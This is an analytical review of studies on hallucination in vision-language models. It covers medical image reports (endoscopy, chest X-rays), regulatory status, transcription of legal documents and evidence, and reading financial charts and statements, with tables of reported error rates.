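In *Hallucination-Aware Multimodal Benchmark for Gastrointestinal Image Analysis with Large Vision-Language Models*, Khanal, Pokhrel and colleagues had GPT-4o write a short report on each of 1,816 endoscopy images. The prompt covered 12 questions about matters such as polyps, bleeding and visible instruments. Specialists then marked each sentence as accurate or hallucinated and corrected the false ones, producing a dataset called Gut-VLM. Only 30.4% of GPT-4o's reports were entirely correct, while 1.7% had a hallucination in every sentence and the rest contained both accurate and hallucinated sentences.

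GPT-4o scores much higher when each answer is counted separately. On the 366 test images, it answered 86.0% of the 12 questions correctly in its reports. If errors were spread at random, that accuracy would get all 12 answers right in only 16% of reports (0.86¹²), so it is not surprising that only 30.4% were fully correct. A vendor could honestly advertise 86% accuracy even though a hospital would have to correct about seven reports in ten.

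Khanal and colleagues used the corrections to train four small open models in two ways. The standard method taught a model to write the corrected report. The second, which they call hallucination-aware fine-tuning, taught it to mark the false sentences in GPT-4o's report and then rewrite them. LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy on the 12 questions rose from 50.9% before this training to 83.1% with the standard method and 90.9% with hallucination-aware fine-tuning.

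The 90.9% should probably be compared with the 86.0% that GPT-4o's own drafts scored. Reports from the second method matched the reference wording about as closely as GPT-4o's did (0.89 and 0.87 on ROUGE-L, against 0.54 for the standard method). This suggests that the trained model had GPT-4o's draft to work from during the test as well. If so, it improved that draft by about five points. A specialist rated 30 reports from each version on a five-point scale. The two methods scored similarly, averaging 3.24 and 3.36, well above the untrained model's 1.90.

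### Errors peculiar to drafted reports

Radiologists' reports often include information that does not come from the image. A radiologist may call an effusion "unchanged" after comparing it with an earlier scan, or mention a cough because the referring doctor did. A model trained on single images paired with these reports will learn such phrases too. It may then describe a change since an earlier scan, even when it was not given one or none exists.

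Lim, Lee and colleagues measured this kind of error in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025). Five medical models wrote reports on chest X-rays from 478 emergency patients in Seoul, without access to clinical histories or earlier images. Three chest radiologists rated these reports and the original ones without knowing their source. Hallucination here meant information that a single frontal X-ray cannot provide: an earlier scan, a side view, the patient's history or a measurement. All columns of the table except the last give percentages of ratings.

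| Author of the report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Acceptable with minor edits or none | Hallucination | Median words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9 | 74.3 | 0.1 | 5 |
| AIRead | 5.3 | 84.5 | 0.3 | 10 |
| MedGemma | 16.8 | 71.4 | 5.4 | 275 |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5 | 65.6 | 17.4 | 19 |
| MedVersa | 25.9 | 63.7 | 12.3 | 46 |
| Lingshu | 43.0 | 41.1 | 11.0 | 32 |

MedGemma wrote by far the longest reports and hallucinated less than the other open models, so length does not explain these differences. Clear writing did not indicate accuracy either. The raters found Lingshu's language clearer than the radiologists', but Lingshu had the most serious misses and failed to report any of the nine cases of pneumothorax.

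AIRead's 0.3% hallucination rate in this study did not include invented findings, so it does not mean that the reports were almost free of false statements. Same-day CT scans showed no lung opacity (a hazy or solid area) in 221 patients, and AIRead reported one in 65 of them. Some of those X-rays may have looked hazy, but the statements were still wrong about the patients.

AIRead's lead over the radiologists also calls for caution. Both senior authors work at Soombit.ai, which makes the model. Trainees wrote many of the original reports, specialists covering extra shifts during a doctors' strike wrote others, and a five-word report leaves out a lot.

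Reports can also put a finding on the wrong side of the body. By convention, an X-ray is displayed as if the patient were facing the viewer, so the patient's left appears on the right of the image. The words "left" and "right" also fit equally well into most sentences. Lim and colleagues counted this error in their acceptability ratings, so the hallucination column does not include it.

Copying from the clinical history is harder to detect because the copied finding is often in the image. If a referral note includes "follow-up of left effusion", a model can report the effusion without using the image and will usually be right. A tester can check for copying by running the same X-ray with two notes, one of which names a finding absent from the image. Withholding the history prevents copying but also removes information that a radiologist would want, so hospitals will probably supply it and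 need to test for copying.

A model that receives earlier scans can make real comparisons with them. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, which was built to do this. Radiologists found at least one false or faulty sentence in 12.3% of its reports and 11.0% of the original reports, a difference that could be due to chance. Omissions were clearly more common in the model's reports, at 12.7% compared with 8.0%.

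In two other studies, AI reports raised more false alarms than radiologists' reports did. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large chest X-ray study in which false findings appeared in 11.3% of ratings of AI reports and 9.7% of ratings of radiologists' reports. Missed findings were nearly equal, at 18.5% and 17.8%. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) summarises another study, in which 88.4% of AI reports were acceptable under the standard criterion, about the same as for radiologists. The AI reports caught more of the abnormalities needing attention but raised more false alarms, and fewer were usable without edits. Most of the chest radiologists in a survey did not consider them reliable enough to replace human reports.

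### Whether medical training helps

Kim and colleagues compared seven general models with four medical ones on seven tasks and found that the medical models hallucinated more, despite their training on medical material. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The reported test statistic implies that the general model did better in 27 of the 28 possible pairings. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 87.6% with an ordinary prompt and more than 97% when it reasoned step by step, while MedGemma ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

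Kim and colleagues conclude that safety comes from broad training and reasoning ability rather than from specialisation. Their comparison cannot separate these effects, because the general models included some of the largest commercial systems of the time. Isolating the effect of medical training would require testing the same model before and after that training. The tasks also dealt with medical reasoning and finding information, mostly in text, so they provide little evidence about how models read X-rays.

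*MedVH* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination on chest X-rays, comes closer. Some questions came with an unrelated image in place of the X-ray, such as a retina or an X-ray of another organ, and included the answer option that the question did not suit the image. Other questions assumed a finding that the X-ray did not show. The table gives results for both kinds of question in percent, along with accuracy on comparable questions without a false assumption and the share of diseases in drafted reports that were false.

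| Model | Noticed the wrong image | Noticed the false assumption | Correct without a false assumption | False diseases in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V (general) | 97.8 | 35.6 | 18.6 | 66.5 |
| LLaVA (general) | 1.4 | 2.0 | 36.6 | 76.0 |
| MiniGPT (general) | 2.4 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 93.8 |
| LLaVA-Med (medical) | 11.0 | 0.4 | 16.8 | 73.7 |
| LLM-CXR (chest X-ray) | 10.4 | 4.6 | 24.4 | 57.0 |
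| XrayGPT (chest X-ray) | 16.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 57.6 |
| CheXagent (chest X-ray) | 15.4 | 18.2 | 54.0 | 46.1 |

Gu, Chen and colleagues conclude that medical models hallucinate more than general ones, despite doing better on standard tasks. That conclusion depends almost entirely on GPT-4V's results, because the other two general models detected fewer wrong images than any medical model in the table. When models drafted reports from inputs that were not designed to mislead, the three chest X-ray models had the lowest shares of false diseases.

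The ranking also depends on how one combines accuracy on questions with a trap and accuracy on questions without one. The researchers use the harmonic mean, as F1 does for precision and recall. For false assumptions, CheXagent scores 0.27 and GPT-4V 0.24, although GPT-4V detected almost twice as many of them. For wrong images, GPT-4V scores 0.39 and CheXagent 0.22.

However, CheXagent had a serious weakness. It rejected most answers suggested in the prompt, including 96.4% of wrong ones and 76.8% of correct ones. After a wrong suggestion, it found the right answer only 9.4% of the time, compared with 46.2% when the prompt suggested nothing. It had apparently learned a lot about chest X-rays in training but little about how to judge a claim. A system in which a general model broke up the question and a chest X-ray model answered the parts did better than the best single models.

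The endoscopy experiment gives clearer evidence that training helps, because it tested the same model before and after. Training with the standard method on only 1,450 images raised LLaVA-1.6-7B's accuracy by 32 points. Some of that gain may have come from learning the usual answers to the 12 questions rather than from using the images better, since many endoscopy images presumably show no bleeding and no foreign object. Asking the trained model the same questions without the images would have shown how much.

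A company's figures for its own product also favour specialisation. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the radiology company Harrison.ai, gives hallucination rates of 5.7% for its own model and 10.8% for Gemini 2.5. But two other specialist systems, MAIRA-2 (19.3%) and MedRAX (53.8%), did much worse than Gemini, so a buyer can infer very little about a model's hallucination rate from the label "medical". Training on a particular kind of image and task seems to improve performance on that task, but a hospital would still have to check what the model does with the wrong patient's X-ray or a mistaken referral note.

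### AI drafts in routine use

Radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a US system of 12 hospitals, used AI drafts of X-ray reports in live care between November 2023 and April 2024. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues describe the results in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (2025). Northwestern built the model itself. It has about 211 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The model receives the X-ray, one earlier study, the reason for the examination and the radiologist's name, and produces a draft in about three seconds. The radiologist edits the draft in the usual reporting software.

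Radiologists spent an average of 160 seconds on each of 11,980 reports drafted by a model, compared with 189 seconds on a matched set from before they had the model. This is a saving of 15.5%, with a margin of error from about 8 to 51 seconds saved per report. The number of edits they made was typically 31% of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays.

Colleagues reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Omissions and extraneous content were no more common in the AI-drafted reports. Radiologists later added corrections or other notes to 17 reports with drafts and 16 without.

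These results are encouraging, but they do not rule out a small increase in errors. A review of 400 reports in each group could miss a rare false finding, and mistakes are corrected later only if someone notices them. Radiologists also chose when to use the draft, so they may have used it more on easy cases. The study compared each radiologist's work before and after the model became available, without assigning cases at random.

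Huang and colleagues also had the system flag urgent, unexpected pneumothoraces, without showing the alerts to doctors. It screened 97,651 studies and flagged 78, of which 22 had no pneumothorax according to the radiologist's final report. It caught 24 of the 33 cases that met the definition. Its specificity was 99.9%, but more than a quarter of its flags were false because the condition was so rare. A hospital should ask how many alerts will be false as well as how accurate the system is on patients without the condition.

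Other studies also report faster or better work. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who started from Janus-Pro-CXR drafts averaged 4.36 for report quality, against 4.12 for those who wrote their own reports. A senior radiologist revised every report before it went out, a check that many hospitals may lack. Drafts from another model, KARA-CXR, cut reading time by about a quarter, according to Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025). Doctors also accepted more of the drafts as the trial went on. They may have learned when the model was reliable, or started checking less carefully. Planting a few known errors in the drafts would help to tell which.

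### What the FDA has and has not decided

Two companies have received Breakthrough Device Designation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for software that drafts radiology reports. In June 2026, Aidoc announced the designation for First Read, which writes preliminary text for chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026). Harrison.ai announced its own in November.

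The Breakthrough designation gives a company more contact with the FDA during development and priority in the review of its application. It does not permit the company to sell the device, and it does not mean the FDA has found the device safe or its reports accurate. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), the company's press release, states that the software is for investigational use only. It adds that 16% of Breakthrough devices have received marketing authorisation, though many of the rest may still be in development. The release also reports that draft reports cut reporting time by 49% in a pilot study, and that they contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. It gives no rate of false findings, which readers would need to weigh the benefit.

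The FDA has not yet settled how to judge such products. In August 2026 it asked for public comments on a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which it describes as neither draft nor final guidance. The law firm Covington warns in its summary, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), that formal guidance could still be several steps away.

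The paper rates risk on two scales, one for how independently the software acts, from giving information to taking action without supervision, and one for how much harm could follow if someone relies on an incorrect output. The seriousness of a false statement therefore depends on what the user might do with it, as with the severity weights for an invented tumour and an invented scar. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is also considering whether software for patients carries more risk than software for professionals, because patients are less able to judge an output. A radiologist can compare a draft with the X-ray, but this lowers the risk only if the radiologist does so.

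*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a more detailed account by the consultancy Innolitics, lists ten areas the FDA proposes for testing before a device goes on sale. One treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure, and another covers whether answers stay the same across repeated runs and changes of wording. The tests would apply to the finished product as hospitals will use it, rather than to the underlying model alone. None of the ten areas, as Innolitics lists them, specifically covers whether an answer depends on the image, so a company could pass them all without running an image-removal test.

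After these tests, a company would confirm performance in more realistic conditions. The options range from tests on past cases to prospective studies, and include "shadow deployment", in which the software runs on current patients' data but doctors do not see its output. Northwestern tested its pneumothorax alerts this way. The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before approval in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards, for example by having clinicians review samples of real outputs. Innolitics, which helps companies through FDA review and has lobbied for this exchange, argues that monitoring catches failures that no earlier study could predict. This is true of rare errors and changes in the underlying model, but patients would face those errors while the evidence accumulated.

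Sources disagree about whether any regulated device uses generative AI. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that no device on the US market used it in a regulated way. Innolitics points to UpDoc, cleared by the FDA in December 2025, which uses a language model for conversation and fixed rules to determine treatment. That design prevents the model from inventing a dose, but a report-drafting system cannot use it in the same way because the model has to write the report itself.

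## Testing models on scanned legal documents and evidence

There is much less direct evidence on how well models read legal documents than on how well they read medical images, perhaps partly because most contracts and case files are confidential. Legal material is also more varied, since a lawyer may need a model to read a scanned contract, a handwritten court form, a passport, a page from a government archive or a photograph that one side offers as evidence. The closest studies used 15 images of a lease form, 175 pages from a Uruguayan archive, 400 test items about damaged cards, receipts and similar papers, and 30 traffic signs. None tested the leading models of December 2026.

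### Likely words in place of illegible ones

Older optical character recognition (OCR) software identifies letters mainly by their shape, so a damaged letter often produces a visible error, such as "terrnination" or "£2,#00". A multimodal model also uses the language patterns it learned in training, so it tends to fill a gap with something that fits, just as models read an altered "MMOTEL" sign as "MOTEL". A lawyer who checks a transcript will notice "terrnination" but has no reason to question an incorrect rent of £2,900. Older software can also turn a damaged 4 into a clean 9, but more of its errors are easy to see.

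Westermann and Savelka reported this kind of substitution on a lease in *Analyzing Images of Legal Documents* (December 2024). They filled in the first page of Ontario's standard tenancy form with three sets of details, made five images of each, and asked GPT-4o to extract 14 fields exactly as they appeared. It got 73% of the fields right overall.

| Image of the form | Fields correct, out of 42 |
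|---|---|
| Typed, screenshot | 41 |
| Neat handwriting, good photograph | 31 |
| Neat handwriting, poor photograph | 29 |
| Untidy handwriting, good photograph | 27 |
| Untidy handwriting, poor photograph | 25 |

An old phone and bad light reduced the number of correct fields by only two out of 42 each time, although the paper stresses image quality. Handwriting seems to have reduced accuracy more, but the typed forms also had the advantage of being screenshots.

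GPT-4o changed "Jame" to "Jane" and "Wane" to "Wayne". On the handwritten forms, it read 15 of 16 landlord and first-tenant names correctly when the names were common, but only 2 of 16 when they were rare names that resembled common ones. One of the untidy forms was in cursive, which could explain at most eight of those 14 errors. The model also read "Farmer" as "Sampath", which is hard to explain as a correction towards a more common name.

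GPT-4o got the town right on every form, and the towns were all real Ontario cities such as Toronto and Hamilton. House numbers are harder to guess, and the model read them correctly in only 1 of the 12 handwritten images. Westermann and Savelka note that even the neatly written house numbers could be difficult to read, so a person might also have failed to read some of them, but could have said so.

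### What the character error rate leaves out

Researchers usually score transcription by the character error rate (CER). They count the smallest number of single-character changes that would turn the model's text into the correct text, and divide by the length of the correct text:

$$\text{CER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

S is the number of wrong characters, D the number of missing ones, I the number of added ones, and N the number of characters in the correct text. The word error rate (WER) is the same formula applied to whole words.

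A transcript with a low character error rate (CER) can still contain a serious error. One wrong digit in 500 characters gives a CER of 0.2%, but if that digit turns a monthly rent of £2,400 into £2,900, the total due over a five-year lease is wrong by £30,000. A transcript of the same page that spells "tenant" as "tenent" ten times has a CER of 2%, but the misspelling doesn't change the amount due.

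A low CER can also leave many wrong values in a large set of documents. If errors fell at random, a CER of 1.72% would corrupt about 16% of ten-digit account numbers (1 − 0.9828¹⁰). Real errors tend to cluster, so the true share could be higher or lower, and measuring it requires scoring the account numbers themselves.

### The Uruguayan archive

*When Low CER is Not Enough* (Gardella, Mariño and colleagues, July 2026) compared 17 systems, one of them in two modes, on 175 microfilmed pages, mostly typewritten documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973 to 1985. The best median character error rate (CER) was 1.72%. Historians and human rights investigators rely on this archive, so a wrong name can matter a great deal. Because the archive is sensitive, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, which excluded GPT, Claude and Gemini. A law firm with confidential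 files may face the same restriction.

The table gives error rates in percent for six of the systems.

| System | Type | Median CER | Mean CER | Median WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 with reasoning | General multimodal | 1.7 | 11.2 | 5.0 |
| Gemma 4 | General multimodal | 3.3 | 10.1 | 9.4 |
| Surya-OCR | Multimodal, built for documents | 4.0 | 8.9 | 11.4 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.5 | General multimodal | 5.2 | 9.3 | 14.4 |
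| DocTR | Older OCR | 5.7 | 10.2 | 25.2 |
| Tesseract | Older OCR | 11.9 | 20.9 | 29.6 |

Gardella and colleagues conclude that multimodal models consistently beat older OCR, but only the median error rates mostly support this; the means do not. DocTR had a lower mean character error rate than 9 of the 14 multimodal entries in the full comparison, including Qwen 3.6 with reasoning. The multimodal models read most pages very well but a few disastrously. They sometimes skipped large parts of a page, and sometimes repeated text endlessly, often after a long row of dots. A firm that looked only at the median would not expect these failures, but checking the length of each transcript should catch many of them.

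MiniCPM-V and DocTR had similar median character error rates, but DocTR's median word error rate was much higher. DocTR's errors were apparently spread over more words than MiniCPM-V's. A multimodal model like MiniCPM-V would produce this pattern if it replaced whole words, but also if it skipped passages.

Gardella and colleagues then read the transcripts closely. They counted an error as a hallucination if the text was plausible but the page did not support it, so mistaking an "e" for a "c" on a damaged page was an ordinary recognition error. In lists of names, models added people who were not on the page, even where the text was clear. Elsewhere they replaced one person or country with another. Most of these substitutions occurred where the page was legible, so a sharper scan would probably not have prevented them.

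The prompt told the models not to invent missing text and to write "[ilegible]" where they could not read the page. When a region contained no recoverable text, most of the models shown still wrote plausible words there. The words differed between models, which is good evidence that they did not come from the image. Models also corrected the original spelling inconsistently. Qwen 3.6 with reasoning corrected "avejas" but left "permamentes" unchanged. This could matter in a dispute about who wrote a document, because a repeated misspelling can help to identify the author.

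The paper gives examples of these errors but does not count them, so it does not show how common they are. It recommends marking the names, dates and identifiers in each document and scoring them separately. Westermann and Savelka had in effect done this by requiring an exact match for each field. A tester could list the parties, dates, sums and notice periods in a set of contracts, and report the share of each that the model copied exactly.

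### Rewarding a model for leaving blanks

Training might teach models to mark illegible text if instructing them to do so does not work reliably. *Seeing is Believing?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, June 2025) introduced a dataset for this purpose, KIE-HVQA, with 2,000 training samples and 400 test items covering identity cards, receipts, invoices and prescriptions. The researchers artificially blurred or covered parts of the answers, and the identity cards were synthetic, with fictional details, so the test may be easier or harder than work with real damaged papers.

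Each character belongs to one of three classes. The model should copy a clear character, copy a partly hidden one that a person could still recognise and note that it is damaged, and replace an unrecognisable one with a space. In one example, the word "Beautiful" has six clear letters, a partly hidden "e", and an unrecognisable "t" and "i". Any reader could guess the word, but the correct answer leaves spaces for the "t" and "i". This rule seems too strict for an ordinary word but right for an account number, where there is no basis for a guess.

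During training, the model earns a reward for each answer. The reward combines three similarity scores, one each for the clear characters, the unclear characters and the final text. Each score uses the edit distance d, which is the same count of changes as in the CER:

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{d}{\text{length of the longer text}}$$

A further factor lowers the reward if the model gets certain counts wrong. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. An answer with reward r gets an advantage of

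$$A = \frac{r - \text{mean of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

Suppose the model writes four answers, of which three say "Beautiful" and one leaves two spaces for the hidden letters. Scored on the final text alone, each guess gets 0.78 because two of its nine characters are wrong, while the answer with blanks gets 1. Dividing by the standard deviation enlarges this small gap, giving the answer with blanks an advantage of 1.5 and each guess −0.5. If all four answers were guesses, their rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing about leaving blanks. This is one reason to show the model worked examples first, as He and colleagues did.

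After training on such examples and then with GRPO, Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaged 58.1 on the test, against 35.0 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 30.2 for GPT-4o and 26.6 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The paper describes the lead over GPT-4o as an improvement of about 28 points in "hallucination-free accuracy". That is misleading, because the score is an average of text similarities. It does not measure how often a model wrote a character that nobody could read, which a lawyer would want to know.

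Much of the lead may also come from learning the format. GPT-4o scored lower on clear characters (22.8) than on unclear ones (36.1). It probably did not read clear text that badly, since an earlier version extracted 98% of the fields from typed lease forms. More likely, the untrained models had trouble sorting characters into the required classes. The worked examples taught this format and alone brought the trained model to 52.2.

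The 5.9 points that GRPO added are better evidence, because by then the model had already learned the format. The model's score on unclear characters also depended on what the reward covered. It was 44.2 with a reward for clear characters only, 54.1 with a reward for the final text only, and 61.3 with all three rewards. Scores on undamaged text hardly changed. These results suggest that a small model can learn to treat damaged text more carefully without getting worse at reading clean text. But some of the training material came from the same receipt collection as part of the test, so a firm would need to try the model on its own documents.

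### Answers that sound right but omit a condition

A model can read every word of a legal document correctly and still omit a condition from its answer. In the example lease, the tenant may leave at the end of year three on six months' notice. "The tenant can leave after three years by giving notice" is a fair everyday summary, but a tenant who relied on it could give one month's notice and remain bound by the lease.

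*Beyond Accuracy* (Noe, Nguyen and colleagues, August 2026) tested a way to catch such answers using two automatic judges. One rated the quality of each answer from 0 to 10, and the other decided only whether the answer meant the same as a reference text. The researchers used 30 UK traffic signs rather than documents because each sign has a fixed legal meaning. They covered up to 90% of each sign and collected 4,680 answers from four systems, all built on GPT-4o.

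Of the 1,181 answers that scored above 7 for quality, 373 (32%) failed the equivalence test. These made up 8.0% of all cases. The failure rate among high-scoring answers was 22% when the whole sign was visible and between 54% and 63% when 30% or less was visible, so a high quality score was least reliable when most of the sign was hidden. The choice of judge also changed which system came first. Free step-by-step reasoning had the highest average quality, but a version with three fixed stages of reasoning produced equivalent answers more often (27.9% against 23.4%).

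The strict judge may have been too strict. The first author labelled 49 answers by hand and disagreed with the judge on 17, each time accepting an answer it had rejected. One kind of disagreement involved a sign that requires drivers to slow down enough to stop immediately. An answer telling them to reduce speed and proceed with caution seemed equivalent to an ordinary reader but left out the legal condition. Noe and colleagues acknowledge that they wrote the reference texts themselves, without using the wording of the regulations, and that nobody with legal training labelled the answers. Both judges were also GPT-4o, the model they were judging.

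The 8.0% is therefore weak evidence about error rates in legal work. The method is still worth copying because it needs only one extra model call per answer. A law firm could take the reference from the clause and have two lawyers label a sample of the judge model's decisions.

### What courts require of machine readings

US Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires a party that calls an expert to show that the expert's methods are reliable. The rule covers experts who rely on AI, but it does not clearly cover AI output offered without an expert. Proposed Rule 707 would cover such output, but it may never take effect.

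In May 2026, the federal judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided not to recommend the rule for now (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). It rewrote the draft and planned to have technology experts examine it in the autumn. The new version would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. A court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances, and the other side would have to receive notice.

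The American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years away at the earliest. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

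Rule 707 might not apply to most misread documents even if it took effect. It would cover only output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. Anyone can read a clear lease aloud, so the rule probably wouldn't cover an ordinary transcript. It would be more likely to cover a model's reading of badly faded microfilm, or its opinion that two signatures match.

Furman's report cites no court decision whose outcome depended on a model misreading a document or photograph. According to the report, a few commentators told the committee that AI evidence offered without an expert is not yet a problem. Many others, including the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties already present such evidence, especially in criminal cases.

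The lack of a known case is weak evidence that misreadings are rare. No court will mention a wrong figure if a lawyer corrects it before filing or if nobody notices it. Invented case citations come to light more easily because the other side looks them up.

The committee is also working on a draft Rule 901(c) for deepfakes. A party that challenged an exhibit would first have to produce evidence that generative AI had fabricated it. The party offering the exhibit would then have to show that it was more likely than not authentic. The committee sees no need for this rule yet, partly because only fifteen judges in a federal survey reported having dealt with the issue. The rule would address only whether an exhibit is authentic, so it would not prevent a model from misreading the number plate in a genuine photograph.

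The notes to the revised Rule 707 are useful to testers whether or not the rule survives. Under these notes, courts would ask whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar to those of the case, whether the output can be reproduced, and whether independent evaluators had access. The notes also say that convincing validation tests with a low error rate might occasionally replace an expert. GPT-4o's 98% score on typed lease forms would be poor support for its reading of a handwritten one, because it got only 60% to 74% of the fields right on handwritten forms. A low character error rate would also be poor support for a disputed rent, because a transcript can have an error rate of 0.2% and still get the rent wrong.

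## Testing models on financial charts, tables and statements

If a model misreads a revenue figure, the error carries into every growth rate, margin and valuation that an analyst calculates from it. *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of financial modelling tasks, warns that an error in any component can spread through the whole output.

A candlestick chart shows a share price with one bar per trading day. The thick part of the bar runs from the opening to the closing price, and thin lines extend to the day's high and low. Panels underneath often show trading volume. Hu, Xiao and Xu explain in *Do VLMs Truly "Read" Candlesticks?* (2026) that analysts use longer periods to judge the trend and shorter ones to spot turning points. A red bar usually means a rise in mainland China and a fall in the United States. Tables in annual reports print their values, but often state the unit only once, in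 a heading. Financial statements are tables whose lines must add up, which makes some errors easy to detect.

### Where an answer can fail

Suppose an annual report gives revenue of 1,284 million this year and 1,200 million last year, and an analyst asks a model how fast revenue grew and why.

| Step | Example of an error | Would a check on totals catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the figure | Takes all its figures from last year's column | No, because that column also adds up |
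| Reading the value | Reads 1,284 as 1,234 | Usually |
| Reading the unit | Reports thousands instead of millions | No, because every figure shrinks by the same factor |
| Calculating | Divides the increase by this year's revenue and gets 6.5% | No, but repeating the calculation would |
| Explaining | Credits a new product that the report never mentions | No |

In a calculation error, the model reads the figures correctly but computes the wrong result. This still counts as a hallucination if the model states the result as fact. It is worth counting separately from misreading because ordinary software can do the arithmetic but can't restore a misread digit.

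The correct growth rate is

$$\frac{1{,}284 - 1{,}200}{1{,}200} = 7.0\%$$

With revenue misread as 1,234 million, it becomes

$$\frac{1{,}234 - 1{,}200}{1{,}200} = 2.8\%$$

One wrong digit changed the revenue figure by 3.9% but removed more than half of the growth. If true growth is g and a model misreads this year's revenue by a fraction e, the growth rate is off by (1 + g)e. Here true growth was about 7%, so the growth rate was off by 1.07 × 3.9%, or 4.2 percentage points.

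The rest of the statement can expose the error:

| | Millions |
|---|---|
| Product sales | 846 |
| Services | 438 |
| Revenue | 1,284 |
| Cost of sales | 770 |
| Gross profit | 514 |

If the model misreads revenue as 1,234, product sales and services add up to 50 more than the total, and revenue minus cost of sales comes to 464 instead of 514. Both checks are out by 50, and revenue is the only figure they share, so it is the first to recheck. A program should run these checks on the figures the model has copied out, because a model that has to make the figures add up might change one of them.

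A check can fail because the document itself contains conflicting figures, even when the model has read them correctly. *Frontiers in FinTech* (2026) describes a system that looks for such conflicts in financial documents. It flagged 6.2% of the documents, and reviewers confirmed that all the conflicts were genuine. Someone therefore has to look at the original page before correcting anything.

### Values without printed numbers

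Many charts don't label their values, so the reader has to estimate them from the axis, usually with no total to check them against. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces CRBench, a test of this skill. It has 2,453 questions, 2,101 about computer-generated charts and 352 about real ones from sources such as Statista. An answer is correct if it is within 2% of the true value. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

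| | All charts | Real bar charts | Real line charts | Real combined charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.6 | 80.4 | 65.2 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 66.3 | 63.4 | 60.9 | 47.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3 | 53.6 | 47.0 | 37.6 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 15.2 | 27.0 | 16.8 |

The paper argues that most models recognise printed numbers instead of reasoning about the chart. GPT-4o's results fit that claim, but on the 115 questions about real line charts, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, gave only five fewer correct answers than people did. Asking the models to reason step by step hardly changed GPT-4o's and Gemini's scores, and lowered Qwen's to 60.7%.

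The researchers chose the 2% limit because they had found that people's estimates consistently fell within it. In the test itself, people's answers fell outside it on about a fifth of the questions, so some of the models' failures must also be near misses, which are poor estimates rather than inventions. The more serious fault may be false precision, such as reading an unlabelled bar as "$49.3 million" when the chart only supports "about $50 million".

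A 2% tolerance is too loose for growth rates, however. If the model's reading of 1,284 is 2% too low and its reading of 1,200 is 2% too high, it will calculate growth of 2.8%, the same result as with the wrong digit. If the errors are reversed, it will calculate 11.4%. CRBench would mark all four readings correct.

### Questions the chart cannot answer

An analyst may also ask about something the chart does not show. The revenue chart from the first section covers 2023 to 2025, with a rise in 2024 and a fall in 2025. The analyst might ask for revenue in 2022, which the chart does not cover, or ask why revenue fell in 2024, when it actually rose.

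In *CHARTHAL*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 1,062 questions about charts from scientific papers. Some questions are ordinary, some ask for information missing from the chart, some rest on a false premise, and some have nothing to do with the chart. OpenAI's o4-mini drafted the questions and people checked them. GPT-4o then judged whether each free-text answer contained a hallucination. The table gives the percentage of answers without a hallucination. GPT-5 and o4-mini ran at high reasoning effort.

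| Model | Ordinary | Missing information | False premise | Unrelated | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 50.6 | 69.8 | 19.0 | 65.1 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.6 | 52.6 | 49.5 | 36.8 | 49.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.7 | 29.1 | 19.5 | 20.8 | 34.5 |
| o4-mini | 65.3 | 14.5 | 3.3 | 10.8 | 22.8 |

GPT-5's overall score of 34.5% is a poor measure of how well it reads charts, because 77% of the questions have no answer in the chart. A model that declined every question would score about 77%, higher than any of the 15 models tested. The ranking also depends on the share of unanswerable questions. GPT-5 scored 20 points higher than Qwen2.5-VL-72B on answerable questions and 31 points lower on unanswerable ones, so it would score higher overall if fewer than about 39% of an analyst's questions were unanswerable.

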